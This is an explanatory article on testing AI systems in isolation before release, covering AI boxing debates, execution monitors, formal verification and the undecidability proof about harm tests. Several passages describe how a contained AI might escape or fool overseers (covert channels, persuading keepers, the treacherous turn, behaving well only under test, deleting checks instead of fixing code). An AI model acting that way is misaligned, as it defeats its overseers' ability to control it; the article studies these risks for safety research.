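# Simulating an AI system in isolation to predict its harmful effects before release

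## Testing an AI system in isolation before release

Testing an AI system in isolation means running it on computers where its actions do not affect anything outside them, then using the record of what it did to decide whether to release it. Researchers concerned with dangerous AI systems have debated the idea since the early 2000s. They call it boxing, containment or confinement. Babcock, Kramar and Yampolskiy (2017), who wrote guidelines for building such test environments, treat these terms as interchangeable.

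Computer security has long relied on a similar practice. An analyst opens a suspicious file in a sandbox, a walled-off part of a computer with its own storage and little or no network access, and watches what the file does to a copy of an ordinary desktop. Because the analyst doesn't plan to release the file, the sandbox only has to contain it. An AI developer plans to release the system, so the test also has to show how the system will behave in real surroundings, which the sandbox can only imitate.

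### A coding agent and two copies

Suppose a company wants to give a coding agent access to its internal network and its repository, the shared store of its products' source code and the history of every change. The agent is built on a language model, a program trained on very large amounts of text that continues any text it receives, piece by piece. A language model by itself produces only text. It becomes an agent when other software carries out commands in that text and returns the results for the model to continue from, repeating until there are no more commands. Each kind of command the software will carry out is called a tool. This agent has tools for opening and editing files, running programs and sending requests over the network.

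Before giving the agent access, the company's engineers copy the repository onto a separate group of machines and build a simulated network with a database of invented customers, a mail server that delivers no mail, and passwords that don't work on any real system. They give the agent a task from the actual backlog, which is to repair a payment module that rounds some amounts wrongly and fails its automatic checks. The agent can get rid of the failures by correcting the rounding or by deleting the checks. A configuration file in the repository also contains the password to the customer database, which the agent doesn't need for the repair. The engineers record every command, then look at which method the agent chose and whether it used the password. If it does no harm over several hundred tasks of this kind, they connect it to the real repository and network.

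The program in this test, R, consists of everything the company would install: the model, its standing instructions and the software that carries out its commands. The input, D, is everything R receives from the world while it runs, including the task, the contents of each file it opens, error messages and colleagues' replies. The letters come from *Superintelligence Cannot be Contained* (Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues, 2021), where D is the state of the world. The engineers have all of R and can run it as often as they like, but most of D, such as future tasks and replies, does not exist yet. Some of D also depends on what R does. For example, R receives a password as input only if it opens the configuration file. The engineers therefore need a test environment that responds to R's actions, rather than a fixed list of inputs.

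A test is isolated if running the program has no effect outside the test environment other than the verdict. The verdict is the information that engineers deliberately take out to decide on release, and it can be as small as a yes or no or as large as the full record of commands. Fidelity is how closely the test conditions match those the program would meet in real use.

Isolating a test environment makes it less realistic. Programmers often download free software packages from public registries on the internet, and the agent would do the same at work. If the engineers cut the internet connection, the agent is better isolated, but it gets error messages it would never see on the job. The engineers can make downloads work again by putting a frozen copy of the registry inside the test environment, but the copy lacks packages published later. If one of those packages contains hidden instructions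 that an attacker wrote for coding agents, an agent that would follow them still passes the test.

### Three things called simulation

Simulating an AI system can mean running the real program in a closed environment, as the company does with its agent. The engineers then observe the program's own behaviour on the inputs they give it, with no modelling error. The risk is that the program runs on real machines with all its abilities, and may find a way out of the environment if there is one.

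They may instead mean imitating the program with another program. An exact imitation is possible in principle, because a universal Turing machine, an idealised computer, can take a description of any other program and that program's input and produce the same result. However, an exact imitation is as capable as the original, so it needs the same isolation. An approximate imitation, such as a small model trained to predict what a large one would do, takes less computing power and is perhaps less dangerous. But it makes its own errors, which are likely to be worst in unusual situations, for which its builders had the fewest examples, and serious harm may well occur in those situations.

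Simulation can also mean imitating the world around the program, for example with invented customers and a mail server that delivers no mail. A flight simulator works this way, with a real pilot in an imitated aircraft. Because the program itself is real, any errors in the simulation are in its surroundings. Those errors can still mislead, just as a pilot can learn the wrong lesson from a badly imitated crosswind.

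In the company's test, simulation means running the real program, or an exact copy of it, on inputs that stand in for the real ones. This is the sense of the word that matters for decisions about release, and much confusion comes from mixing it up with other senses. An engineer who claims that the company can simulate its agent perfectly may be right about the program, which anyone with the files can copy bit for bit, but wrong about the world in which the agent will run.

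### Chalmers's virtual world

The philosopher David Chalmers gave the proposal its best-known early form. *the leakproof singularity* (2009), a blog report of one of his talks, shows that he based it partly on how he expected advanced AI to develop. He thought simulated evolution was a more promising route than direct programming, brain emulation or learning. Such evolution would take place in a virtual world, and a virtual world that people had built and could monitor also seemed to him the safest place for it.

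Chalmers argued in 2010 that even builders who have designed a system to be benign will want to verify that it is benign before they give it free access to the world. A system with a body competes with people for space and energy and can act on them physically. In a virtual world, it can act freely without physically affecting ours, while people study its behaviour in many different environments. If they are satisfied with its behaviour, they lower the barriers gradually, allowing limited communication first and only later physical connections and access to the system's own code. Otherwise, they leave the system in the virtual world. Chalmers was reluctant to have anyone switch off the simulation, since the systems inside might be conscious, and suggested slowing its clock instead.

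Chalmers called the ideal a leakproof singularity, where "singularity" means the runaway growth in machine intelligence that might follow once AI systems design better AI systems. He argued that this ideal is unattainable, because people can learn from a virtual world only by observing it, and observing it lets out information that affects them. People also decide whether to release the system, so a system that can talk to them could promise to cure diseases or end poverty in exchange for access to the outside world. Even without talking, a sufficiently intelligent system with access to human texts could learn enough about human psychology to behave in ways that lead observers to release it. Chalmers therefore wanted to restrict information in both directions, with as little as possible about people reaching the system. He still expected a virtual world to fail to contain a system far more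 intelligent than humans, but he defended using one in the early stages because it would give people time to observe the system and would be safer than starting with embodied machines.

The coding agent's test has no inward barrier, because its language model has learned from human writing before the test begins, and the copied repository contains the engineers' names and comments and reflects their habits. Removing all of this would leave an agent that could not do the job and a test repository unlike the one it will work in. Only the outward barrier and the staged release from Chalmers's proposal still apply to systems of this kind.

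### Yampolskiy's answer and Bostrom's boxing

Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist at the University of Louisville, replied in detail in *Leakproofing the singularity* (2011). He tried to turn Chalmers's ideal into a defined problem, the "artificial intelligence confinement problem", and proposed a protocol for a more secure environment. He claimed only that the protocol might delay the harm while people drew some benefit from the system. In *The AI containment problem*, a later essay for general readers, he still considers secure long-term confinement unlikely and hopes to give researchers a little more time. One difficulty is covert channels, paths by which information leaves a system although nobody built them to carry any. In his example, a system uses its control of its processor's cooling fan to send Morse code.

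Yampolskiy also suggested narrowing the channel that a confined system's keepers open on purpose, for instance by allowing only yes-or-no answers. He was stricter than Chalmers about release and, as Alfonseca and colleagues report, held that people should never let an AI out of its box. On that view, a test for release has no purpose. Chalmers disagreed, answering that someone will probably build an unconfined system sooner or later, and that it would be better if the first one were benign. His answer is convincing only if observers can distinguish a benign system from one that behaves well because it is in the box.

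In his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom divided the ways to keep a very capable AI system from doing harm into motivation selection, which shapes what the system aims at, and capability control, which limits what it can do. *Superintelligence 13*, a reading group's summary of the relevant chapter, lists boxing under capability control, which means minimising the system's interaction with the outside world. It also lists incentives to cooperate, "stunting" the system with poor hardware or little information, and tripwires, which are tests that people run without the system's knowledge, shutting it down if it crosses some boundary. Testing a system in isolation before release combines the confinement used in boxing with the kind of testing used in tripwires.

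According to *Can developers just keep the AI in a box?*, from If Anyone Builds It, burying the computers under a dozen metres of concrete and letting nobody near them would produce an AI that is "safe, but useless". Temporary isolation avoids this problem because the company eventually gets a working agent. But isolation offers no protection after it ends, and safety then depends on whether the engineers drew the right conclusion from what they saw.

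Testing an AI system in isolation can lead researchers to the wrong conclusion about how it will behave after release. In the scenario excerpted in *Nick Bostrom on the Dangers of Superintelligent Machines*, researchers test a developing AI in a sandbox, find that it becomes more cooperative as it grows more intelligent, and release it, with disastrous results. Bostrom called this the treacherous turn. In the familiar version, the system cooperates strategically while it is weak and strikes once it is strong. Another version needs no deception during the test. A system whose goal is to make its sponsor happy gives helpful answers until it can achieve that goal more effectively by putting electrodes into the sponsor's brain. A more ordinary failure could occur when a company tests a coding agent on a copy of a repository in which a rounding error makes checks fail. If the copy blocks deletions,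 the agent corrects the rounding every time, but it deletes the checks in the real repository, where deletions are allowed. The engineers' test record would be accurate but would still mislead them about how the agent behaves after release.

### From thought experiment to practice

*The AGI Containment Problem* (2016) predicted that prudent teams building artificial general intelligence, meaning systems with broadly human-level abilities, would test their systems extensively before use, and warned that the testing itself might be unsafe. A year later, Babcock and colleagues wrote guidelines saying that a container has to withstand information leaks, attempts to manipulate the people outside, and cyberattacks launched from within. Most of the debate about whether an AI system could be contained took place without a detailed design for the container. *Guillotine* (2025), which designs a hypervisor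 (the software layer that runs and supervises virtual machines) for hostile AI models, claims to be the first work to spell out what confinement would mean at the level of hardware and operating software.

AI developers now routinely test new models before release in closed environments, with simulated files, networks and tools much like the company's own. In 2026, the isolation failed in some of these environments, and agents under test reached the internet.

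The value of such a test depends on three questions. The first is whether containment requires it. Alfonseca and colleagues argue that it does, because a control rule that lets an AI system run only when it is harmless depends on a harm test, and that test has to simulate the system in isolation. A company that could make its agent safe just by restricting what it may access would have less need of the forecast. The second question is whether engineers can seal the environment tightly enough when the program inside may be trying to escape and they still need to get the test result out. The third is whether the agent's behavior with a copied repository and invented customers predicts its behavior with the real ones, on inputs that nobody had when the test ran.

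## Why containment is said to require simulation

Alfonseca and colleagues argue for simulation in a single sentence that leads up to a proof about what computers can decide. They write R(D) for the program R running on the input D. They call a machine that runs R containable if some control strategy stops it from acting on the world when there is "a reason to predict" that R(D) will harm humans, and lets it act otherwise.

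Under this definition, a containment strategy has to distinguish harmful runs from harmless ones and stop only the harmful ones. Burying the machine in concrete isn't containment, because it stops harmless runs as well.

### From a control rule to an isolated run

Alfonseca and colleagues divide the work between two procedures. The harm test answers whether a run will harm people, and the control rule acts on the answer:

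```
Harm(R, D):
    if R(D) is harmful to humans, return TRUE
    otherwise, return FALSE

Control(R, D):
    if Harm(R, D) is TRUE, disable R(D)
    otherwise, allow R(D)
```

Control is easy to write for anyone who already has Harm. Harm, as written, contains no method. It only restates the question and requires the right answer for every program and every input. The sentence about simulation supplies the missing method. With the definition behind it, the reasoning has four steps:

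1. A control rule that blocks harmful runs and allows harmless ones needs a harm test.
2. Carrying out the harm test must not itself harm anyone.
3. The test must therefore simulate R(D) and predict its harmful consequences.
4. It must do so in isolation, without any effect on the outside world.

This wording is almost identical in the 2016 preprint and the 2021 journal article, but the claims around it changed. Alfonseca and colleagues called containment impossible in the preprint, then limited that claim to "total containment" in the article. They also changed their description of the simulations containment requires from "infeasible" to "impossible". The article adds a scenario in which human experts test a perfectly confined system to decide whether to let it out, which ties the argument to testing before release. It also concedes that approximate methods might bring the error rate of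 a harm test very low, though never to zero.

The weak point is the move from step 2 to step 3, because step 2 gives no reason to think that a test has to run the program. It is a good reason for step 4, since a test that does run a dangerous program should run it in isolation. But an engineer can predict that a bridge will collapse by finding a fault in the drawings, without building anything. Step 1 is also questionable, because it assumes that harm can be prevented only by predicting it before the program starts.

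In the same article, Alfonseca and colleagues prove that no algorithm computes Harm correctly for every program and input. The proof covers algorithms that never run R as well as those that do, so the theorem doesn't depend on either step and holds even if the claim about simulation is false.

### Stopping harm without predicting it

An early objection to the preprint, from 2016, was that it overlooks mechanisms that stop harm just as it is about to happen. In the case of the coding agent whose repository contains the password to a customer database, the company could put a filter between the agent and the network to block any request containing the password. Nobody would have to predict whether the agent will try to use the password, because the filter only has to detect the attempt.

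Computer scientists call such a filter an execution monitor. It follows the steps of a running program and halts the program if the next step would break a rule. Firewalls work this way, as do the parts of an operating system that control access to files. Fred Schneider, in *Enforceable Security Policies* (2000), asked which rules a monitor can enforce if it knows only the steps so far and can do nothing but halt the program. He found that such a rule has to meet three conditions:

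- **Each run passes or fails by itself.** A general rule against leaking secrets does not meet this condition, because whether an output reveals a secret depends on what the program would have put out if the secret had been different.
- **Nothing later can repair a violation.** A monitor can't let a forbidden step pass in the hope that the program will make up for it, because the program may stop first.
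- **Every violation shows up after a finite number of steps.** Otherwise there is never a moment at which the monitor should step in.

The last two conditions are easy to state in symbols. Let P(σ) mean that run σ obeys the rule, let τ be a finite run, and let σ[..i] be the first i steps of σ. Then:

- if P(τ) is false, P(τσ) is false for every continuation σ;
- if P(σ) is false, there is some i for which P(σ[..i]) is false.

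Rules that meet all three conditions are safety properties. Roughly, they require that some specified bad thing never happens. In one of Schneider's examples, a program may not send any messages after it has read a file. The monitor only has to remember whether the program has read a file. The company could use the same rule to cut off its agent's network access as soon as the agent opens the customer database.

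A monitor of this kind can't make a program do anything. Schneider's example is a seller who has taken a customer's money. A monitor can stop the seller from doing anything except delivering the goods, but it can't make the seller deliver them. It also can't enforce some safety properties. If a rule says that no user may wait more than a fixed number of seconds for a resource, halting the program doesn't help, because time still passes. These limits matter for AI systems that people rely on, such as an agent that should pass on emergency calls. Such an agent can do harm by doing nothing, and halting it makes the harm worse.

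Where a monitor does work, it can succeed even though a harm test is impossible. Hamlen, Morrisett and Schneider, in *Computability Classes for Enforcement Mechanisms* (2006), give the example of a rule that a program must never write to the boot sector, the part of a disk that a computer reads when it starts up. No algorithm can decide for every program whether it will ever write there. A monitor enforces the rule anyway, by waiting until the program is about to write there and then stepping in. The same reasoning applies to harm to people, provided that harm always involves an act from a known list. (Hamlen and colleagues also corrected the earlier result. Schneider's conditions let in some rules that no monitor can enforce, so they mark an outer limit.)

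Developers can sometimes enforce a rule without detecting violations. Hamlen and colleagues describe a system that must hide a file's existence from untrusted programs. A monitor can't enforce this, because it would have to compare a program's behavior with how the program would have behaved if the file didn't exist. But an administrator can alter each program beforehand so that its directory listings leave the file out. The company could similarly remove the database password from the repository, and then it wouldn't need to predict whether the agent would have used it.

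These methods fit the definition of a containable machine better than they fit Control. The definition requires a strategy that stops the machine when there is reason to predict harm, as there is just before a forbidden write. Alfonseca and colleagues set up Control so that it must answer before the run begins, but containment doesn't require this.

The main difficulty in monitoring is recognising harmful acts. Schneider warned that a rule against sending messages is only as good as its definition of sending, since a system may have many ways to send a message, some of them deep inside it. Harmful acts are harder to recognise when they come from an AI agent, because they can look ordinary. For example, an email that persuades a colleague to delete the wrong table looks like any other email. Monitoring also requires some isolation, because a program that can alter the monitor's records or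 rules can get around it, as Schneider pointed out.

### Releasing a run in pieces

A monitor would catch more if it could check outputs a little further ahead, and delayed release is one way to allow this. The developer runs R in isolation for k steps and holds back the outputs. If none is harmful, the developer releases them and runs the next k steps. If any is harmful, the developer stops R and discards the whole block.

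Suppose a program translates an archive of 10,000 documents. Its input is complete before it starts, and it is deterministic, meaning that it always does the same thing with the same input. If the developer can recognise a harmful translation by reading it, delayed release works, even though the developer never finds out whether the program would do harm at some later point. Nothing reaches the outside world until the developer has checked it, and every check ends because every block has only k steps.

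Checking a block of steps at a time also catches harm that no single step reveals. Suppose an agent tries to send out a customer database in twenty small fragments. A monitor that detects the pattern only at the twentieth fragment has already let nineteen through, whereas a developer who holds the whole block until it has been checked can stop all twenty.

The proof by Alfonseca and colleagues applies to deterministic programs, so no general harm test exists even for them. *On Controllability of AI* (Yampolskiy, 2020) remarks that controlling deterministic systems is much easier and "theoretically solvable", which is wrong if it means that such a test exists. Delayed release doesn't require determinism. Language models usually pick among likely continuations at random, so a second run may differ from the first, but the developer can release the recorded outputs instead of running the program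 again.

The fixed input is much more important. Suppose the coding agent emails a colleague to ask whether it may delete an old table, and what it does next depends on the reply. While the developer holds the email back, nobody can reply to it. The developer has three options, none of them good:

- **Release the email and wait.** The block shrinks to a single output, and the developer is back to using an ordinary monitor.
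- **Make up a reply.** The check is then only as good as the match between invented replies and real ones, which is the problem of building a realistic model of the world.
- **Try every possible reply.** Hamlen and colleagues describe a program that does this one step ahead, simulating its next step on every possible input symbol before taking it. Looking further ahead quickly becomes expensive. With only ten possible replies to each message, six exchanges already produce a million different conversations.

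Checking every reply would still miss what people do after reading the email. In *Enforceable Security Policies Revisited*, Basin, Jugé and colleagues distinguish actions a monitor can prevent from actions it can only observe. The company can hold back the agent's email, but once the email is sent, the company may only be able to watch the colleague delete the table.

Delayed release can also fail when an early, harmless act makes later harm unavoidable. Suppose an AI system drives a car, and the developer checks its steering commands in blocks. The first block takes the car onto a motorway, which harms nobody, so the developer releases it. The second block would cause a collision, so the developer holds it back. The car is now travelling at full speed with nobody steering, even though the developer followed the procedure correctly and released only harmless commands.

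To prevent this, the developer would have to release a block only if something else could still bring the car to a safe stop afterwards. In *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024) propose a trustworthy backup system for this reason, since switching off the controller of a moving car isn't safe. They also suggest letting an AI system operate for a limited period and moving to a safe mode unless it passes verification again, which leaves less behaviour to verify each time. Both measures still require prediction, because someone has to work out in advance whether the backup could cope with the traffic after each block. But this forecast is easier than the one Harm requires, because it covers a short period and a backup that can be much simpler than R.

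### Proof in place of a run

Even when a developer needs a prediction, they may be able to make it without running the program. In its *Response to 'Superintelligence cannot be contained'* (2021), a reply to Alfonseca and colleagues, the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER) at the University of Cambridge gives the example of a program that prints "I am not dangerous" and then finishes. Anyone who reads the code knows what it will do. CSER also notes that engineers routinely reason about particular programs and can write programs in ways that make such reasoning easier.

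A formal proof does the same for larger programs. Schneider describes proof-carrying code, in which a supplier delivers a program with a proof that it obeys some rule. The recipient's computer checks the proof before running the program. If the proof is correct, the recipient needs neither a simulation nor a monitor for that rule.

Unlike a test, a proof can also cover inputs that nobody has tried. In a small example from the talk *Provably Safe AI*, researchers trained a system to add numbers but did not know what method it had learned. They used an automated tool to turn that method into ordinary program code, then proved that the code adds any numbers correctly, not just those in the training examples.

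Alfonseca and colleagues dismissed such methods, known generally as formal verification, arguing that they work only for very restricted programs and inputs, such as those used in train scheduling, while a superintelligent machine would take the state of the world as its input. This is a serious objection to today's methods, but it doesn't make simulation necessary. It applies equally to simulation, because nobody can load the state of the world into a test environment either.

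Proving that a program won't harm people is much harder than proving that it adds correctly, because harm happens outside the program. The command to delete a table is the same whether the table is obsolete or holds the only record of patients' allergies. Dalrymple and colleagues therefore want a "guaranteed safe" AI system to have three components:

- **a world model**, which describes mathematically how the system's outputs affect its surroundings;
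- **a safety specification**, which states which effects are acceptable;
- **a verifier**, which shows that the system meets the specification according to the model, or puts an upper limit on the probability that it doesn't.

The model can include a range of possible behaviour instead of an exact prediction of what people will do, and the proof must then hold for the whole range. In the email example, the proof would have to cover a colleague who agrees, one who refuses and one who never answers. A wider range makes the guarantee safer, but fewer useful systems will pass.

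The guarantee depends on the model's accuracy. Dalrymple and colleagues calculate that if the model is wrong with probability at most ε at each step, a property proved for n steps will hold in reality with probability at least (1 − ε)^n. With an error rate of one in 10,000, this lower bound is about 90% over 1,000 steps but about 37% over 10,000.

Critics doubt that anyone can build good enough models. According to *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety*, physics, chemistry and biology have nothing like complete sets of symbolic rules, and even with such rules, nobody could measure the starting conditions accurately enough to derive strong guarantees. The talk *Formal Verification is Overrated* compares what one proposal requires of biology to a thousand years of progress in microbiology and calls it far beyond the state of the art.

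Dalrymple and colleagues anticipated the objection that the world is too complex to model. They reply that a model can include its own uncertainty, and that an AI system able to carry out complicated dangerous plans reliably would itself show that accurate models are possible. The second point is weaker than it looks, because a dangerous system needs to understand the world only well enough for one plan to work, while a proof of safety has to cover everything the system might do. Their best reply is that every safety method depends on assumptions about the world, and a world model at least makes them explicit. A test environment with invented customers and a mail server that delivers no mail also depends on such assumptions.

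But this reply shows only that simulation has some of the same problems, not that proof is practical. Dalrymple and colleagues acknowledge that strong guarantees take a lot of work even for fairly simple properties of software. Some of their nearer-term examples are about equipment, such as computers that nobody can log in to without the right credentials and DNA synthesisers that can't produce certain pathogens. The company with the coding agent could more realistically prove that the network filter works than prove anything about the language model behind it.

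### How much of the "must" survives

Containment does not logically require simulation. Alfonseca and colleagues give no reason why a harm test has to run the program, and a developer can sometimes prevent harm without a harm test. In practice, whether simulation is needed depends on the kind of harm. The company doesn't need to simulate its agent to keep the database password safe, because it can block or remove the password.

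The company has no such remedy for an email that misleads a colleague. No filter reliably recognises such emails, and nobody has proved that the language model won't write them. To find out before release how often its agent writes them, the company will have to run the agent and check its emails. Step 4 of the argument still holds for harms of this kind, because an agent that can mislead colleagues by email could do so during the test, unless the mail server delivers no mail.

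## Why no general test for harm exists

A company that tests many agents can't write one harm test for all of them if the test must give the right answer for every program and every input. Alfonseca and colleagues prove this in a few lines by using a much older result, that no general procedure can determine whether any given program will ever stop.

### The halting problem

A Turing machine is an idealised computer with a finite table of rules and an endless tape divided into cells that each hold one symbol. The machine is always in one of a fixed number of states. At each step, it reads the symbol in the current cell, and the rule for that symbol and state determines what it writes there, whether it moves one cell left or right, and which state it enters next. It halts when no rule applies. According to the Church–Turing thesis, which computer scientists accept but cannot prove, a Turing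 machine can carry out any algorithm. Apart from their limited memory, ordinary computers are universal Turing machines, which can imitate any other Turing machine.

The halting problem is the question of whether a given program, running on a given input, ever stops. It is often easy to answer, as for a program that counts down from ten and stops, or one that keeps adding one to a number forever. But suppose a program goes through the even numbers from 4 upwards and stops at the first one that isn't the sum of two primes. It stops only if Goldbach's conjecture of 1742 is false, so predicting whether it stops means settling one of the oldest open problems in mathematics. Blanchard, Briggs and colleagues (2025), in *Determination of the fifth Busy Beaver value*, report that a Turing machine with only 25 states can carry out this search.

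In 1936 Alan Turing proved that no algorithm solves the halting problem for every program and input. Suppose there were one, called Halts(P, X), which always answered correctly whether program P stops on input X. Then anyone could write this program:

```
Contrary(P):
    if Halts(P, P) is TRUE, loop forever
    otherwise, stop
```

Suppose an algorithm, Halts(P, X), could correctly determine whether any program P stops on any input X. We could then write a program, Contrary, that takes the text of a program P, runs Halts(P, P), and does the opposite of what Halts predicts P will do. When Contrary runs on its own text, it loops forever if Halts predicts that it will stop, and stops if Halts predicts that it will loop forever. Halts is wrong either way, so no such algorithm can exist.

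A yes-or-no question is undecidable if no algorithm answers it correctly, in finite time, for every case. The term applies only to infinite collections of cases. For a single program and a single input, some algorithm always gives the right answer, because either a program that prints "yes" or a program that prints "no" is correct, though it can be hard to know which.

### From halting to harm

Once one question is known to be undecidable, mathematicians can show that others are too by a method called reduction. They show that anyone who could answer the new question could also solve the halting problem. Alfonseca and colleagues do this for harm with a program that has two lines:

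```
HaltHarm(T, I):
    run T on I
    HarmHumans()
```

Here T is any Turing machine, I is any input to it, and HarmHumans is some act that harms people and takes a finite time. The proof then runs as follows:

1. Assume that a harm test, Harm(R, D), gives the right answer for every program R and every input D.
2. Choose any T and I. Let R be HaltHarm, and let D be the pair (T, I).
3. Running T on I harms nobody, because a Turing machine does nothing except write on its own tape.
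4. If T halts on I, HaltHarm goes on to its second line and harms people. If T never halts, HaltHarm never reaches that line.
5. Harm(HaltHarm, (T, I)) is therefore TRUE exactly when T halts on I.
6. Since this works for every T and I, the harm test would solve the halting problem. No algorithm can do that, so the assumption in step 1 is false.

The proof requires only that someone could write HaltHarm and submit it to the test, not that anyone run it. The proof also doesn't depend on what the harmful act is, so defining harm more precisely doesn't avoid the theorem. If HarmHumans deleted a customer database or rang a bell, the same steps would show that no algorithm can predict every deletion or every ring.

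### What the theorem needs to reach a real system

The theorem is about a test for all programs, but a developer wants to contain one particular program. To apply the theorem to a superintelligent machine, Alfonseca and colleagues also assume that R can simulate a universal Turing machine, that D can include any input such a machine could receive, and that R's programming language contains at least one operation that harms people. They conclude that containment is incomputable.

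The assumption that R can run any program and can cause harm doesn't quite support that conclusion, because the proof also requires R to do the harm when the program it is running stops. A computer sealed in a room could run any program it receives and only store the results. It would be universal, but the harm test for it would be trivial because the answer would always be no. The answer would still be no if its programming language included a harmful operation that the computer never carried out.

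Suppose a colleague tells a coding agent, "Run this script, and when it finishes, delete the customer database." If the agent always obeys, it will delete the database if and only if the script finishes. The script can be any program, and no algorithm can determine for every program whether it will finish. So no algorithm can predict what the agent will do in response to every such message, even if the agent never changes. This argument fails if the agent's software stops every script after ten minutes, because engineers can then run the script for ten minutes to find out what happens. It also fails if the agent doesn't have permission to delete databases.

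Alfonseca and colleagues argue that a superintelligent machine can't be restricted in this way, because people will want it to work on epidemics, poverty and climate change. These problems may well require a system that can run a very wide range of programs, but it is much less clear that they require one that will run any program for an unlimited time and then cause harm because the program has finished.

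### Rice's theorem and computer viruses

CSER traces the core of the argument to Henry Gordon Rice, who proved a more general theorem in 1953. Rice's theorem concerns the results a program gives for its inputs. If some programs' results have a property and other programs' results don't, no algorithm can decide for every program whether its results have that property.

The proof uses the same construction as HaltHarm. Take a property that a program lacks if it never gives any result, and choose some program q that has the property. For any T and I, write a new program that first runs T on I and then does whatever q would do with its own input. If T halts, the new program gives the same results as q and has the property. If T doesn't halt, the new program never gives a result and lacks it. An algorithm that recognised the property would therefore solve the halting problem. (If programs that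 never give a result do have the property, the same argument works with its opposite.)

Alfonseca and colleagues describe the theorem as covering any non-trivial property of a Turing machine, which is too broad. Having at most 100 states is a non-trivial property, since some machines have it and others don't, but anyone can check it by counting the states. The theorem also doesn't cover whether a program does harm within its first million steps, because an engineer can run it for that many steps and look. For the same reason, the theorem doesn't apply to a developer who releases a program's outputs in blocks of fixed length.

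The same limit applies to detecting computer viruses. In the 1980s Fred Cohen proved that no program can distinguish every virus from every harmless program. If a perfect detector existed, someone could write a program that runs the detector on itself, spreads if the detector calls it harmless, and does nothing if the detector calls it a virus, so the detector would be wrong either way. *Machines that halt resolve the undecidability of artificial intelligence alignment* (Melo, Máximo and colleagues, 2025) describes an AI model that would defeat any perfect safety test in the same way, by running the test on its own code and misbehaving if it passes. Companies still use virus scanners, which catch many viruses but not all of them.

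### What a run can establish

Running a program in isolation still gives useful answers. Suppose engineers fix the input and can recognise harm when it appears in the record of the run. There are three possible outcomes:

- **The program does harm.** The engineers see this after a finite number of steps, and the answer is yes.
- **The program stops without doing harm.** The answer for this input is no.
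- **The program keeps running and has done no harm so far.** The engineers have no answer yet, and they may never get one.

Harm is therefore semi-decidable under these conditions, meaning that a procedure can confirm harm in finite time whenever it occurs, but may run forever when it doesn't. Waiting longer doesn't help with HaltHarm, because even after a year of watching T run, the engineers don't know whether T will run forever or halt in the next second, with the harmful act to follow.

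The same is true if the engineers want to know whether any input would lead to harm. They can run the program for one step on the first possible input, then for two steps on each of the first two inputs, and so on. This search will eventually find an input that leads to harm if one exists, but will never end if none does.

Engineers can see whether a test is still running, but they can't tell whether it will ever finish. Co-author Iyad Rahwan describes this problem not quite accurately in the Max Planck Society's press release about the article, *We wouldn’t be able to control superintelligent machines*. He warns that nobody would know "whether the containment algorithm is still analyzing the threat" or has stopped to contain a harmful AI.

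Both kinds of answer depend on recognising harm in the record. If the engineers overlook a misleading email, they will wrongly answer no, for reasons unrelated to computability theory.

### Busy beavers

If engineers knew how long a harmful program could wait before acting, they could clear a program by running it for that long. Busy beavers show how hard it can be to find such a deadline. A busy beaver is a Turing machine that starts on a blank tape, eventually halts, and leaves more non-blank symbols behind than any other halting machine with the same number of states. As an illustration, Alfonseca and colleagues imagine trying to block busy beavers instead of harmful machines. Their 2016 preprint restates this as deciding whether a machine will finish with more than k symbols on its tape, which no algorithm can do for every machine.

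The deadline is S(n), the largest number of steps that any machine with n states and two symbols takes before halting, starting from a blank tape. Anyone who knows S(n) can test whether any of these machines halts by running it for S(n) steps. If it hasn't halted by then, it never will. Therefore, no algorithm can compute S(n) for every n, since that algorithm would solve the halting problem for all machines that start on a blank tape, which is also undecidable.

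People can still work out S(n) for particular values of n. When Alfonseca and colleagues published their article in 2021, the exact values were known only up to four states, and about 40 five-state machines remained unresolved. In spring 2024 an online collaboration called bbchallenge completed a proof that S(5) is 47,176,870, using software to check every step. Blanchard and colleagues report that the proof covers 181,385,789 machines. General methods settled all but 13, which needed individual proofs.

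One of the 13 enters an endless loop only after more than 5.41 × 10^51 steps of apparently chaotic behaviour. A computer simulating every step, at a billion steps per second, would take about 10^25 times the age of the universe to reach the loop. Contributors found it using simulators that skip huge numbers of steps at once, and then proved that the machine never halts.

With six states, even the deadline is out of reach. Alfonseca and colleagues gave the record at the time as more than 10^36,534 steps. According to bbchallenge's *BB(6)*, a contributor found the current record holder in June 2025. Blanchard and colleagues give its lower bound as 2↑↑↑5, where each added arrow means repeating the previous operation. This is a tower of powers (2 to the power of 2 to the power of 2, and so on) whose height is the value of a tower of 65,536 twos.

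Ligocki (2025) reports in *TMBR* that in November 2025, 1,416 six-state machines had still not been shown either to halt or to run forever. Whether one of them, Antihydra, halts depends on a problem similar to the Collatz conjecture, an unsolved question about repeatedly halving a number if it is even, or tripling it and adding one if it is odd. *At the Limits of Computability* (2026) still describes the question of whether such machines halt as open.

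Alfonseca and colleagues find it reasonable to assume checking a superintelligent machine for harm is harder than checking a small one for busy-beaver behaviour, because the superintelligent machine has far more states. This may be true of the worst cases, but size alone is a poor guide. A program with a million lines that each print a greeting is far easier to predict than the five-state machine with the late loop. Pessimism about particular cases can also be wrong. In 1990 the computer scientist Allen Brady predicted that nobody would ever prove the value of S(5), but it has since been proved.

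### Particular programs

CSER's main reply is that the theorem concerns arbitrary programs, while engineers study particular ones. It compares this to mathematics, where no procedure can prove or disprove every statement, but mathematicians have proved Pythagoras' theorem.

CSER also challenges the assumption that a superintelligence would run arbitrary programs, arguing that engineers could build a very capable AI system that doesn't. Alfonseca and colleagues quoted Turing's remark that a disciplined person with paper, pencil and rubber is in effect a universal machine. CSER replies that people are still predictable in principle, because they have reasons for what they do and don't carry out programs at random.

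This reply defeats the claim that computability theory makes safe AI impossible, but it doesn't show that anyone can predict the systems developers build. Antihydra is a particular program too, and its rules fit on one line. Nobody designed Antihydra or the machine with the late loop to be difficult, although CSER writes that making a program unpredictable in principle "takes deliberate effort". People found both while searching through small machines. Developers also obtain language models by a kind of search, in which training adjusts billions of numbers until the model performs well, so they can't rely on having designed the model to be predictable. CSER accepts that complex programs may be unpredictable in practice and have unintended consequences.

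### Programs that always stop

Melo and colleagues accept that no test works for every AI system, and propose building systems that can be tested. A language model computes each piece of text with a fixed number of simple operations, so each computation always ends, but the loop that turns the model into an agent may run forever. Melo and colleagues suggest adding a counter that forces the agent into a final state after a set number of steps.

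Limiting an agent to a fixed number of steps removes the undecidability. An agent that can take at most a million steps can read only a limited amount of input, so the number of possible runs is finite. In principle someone could check them all, although there may be far too many to check in practice.

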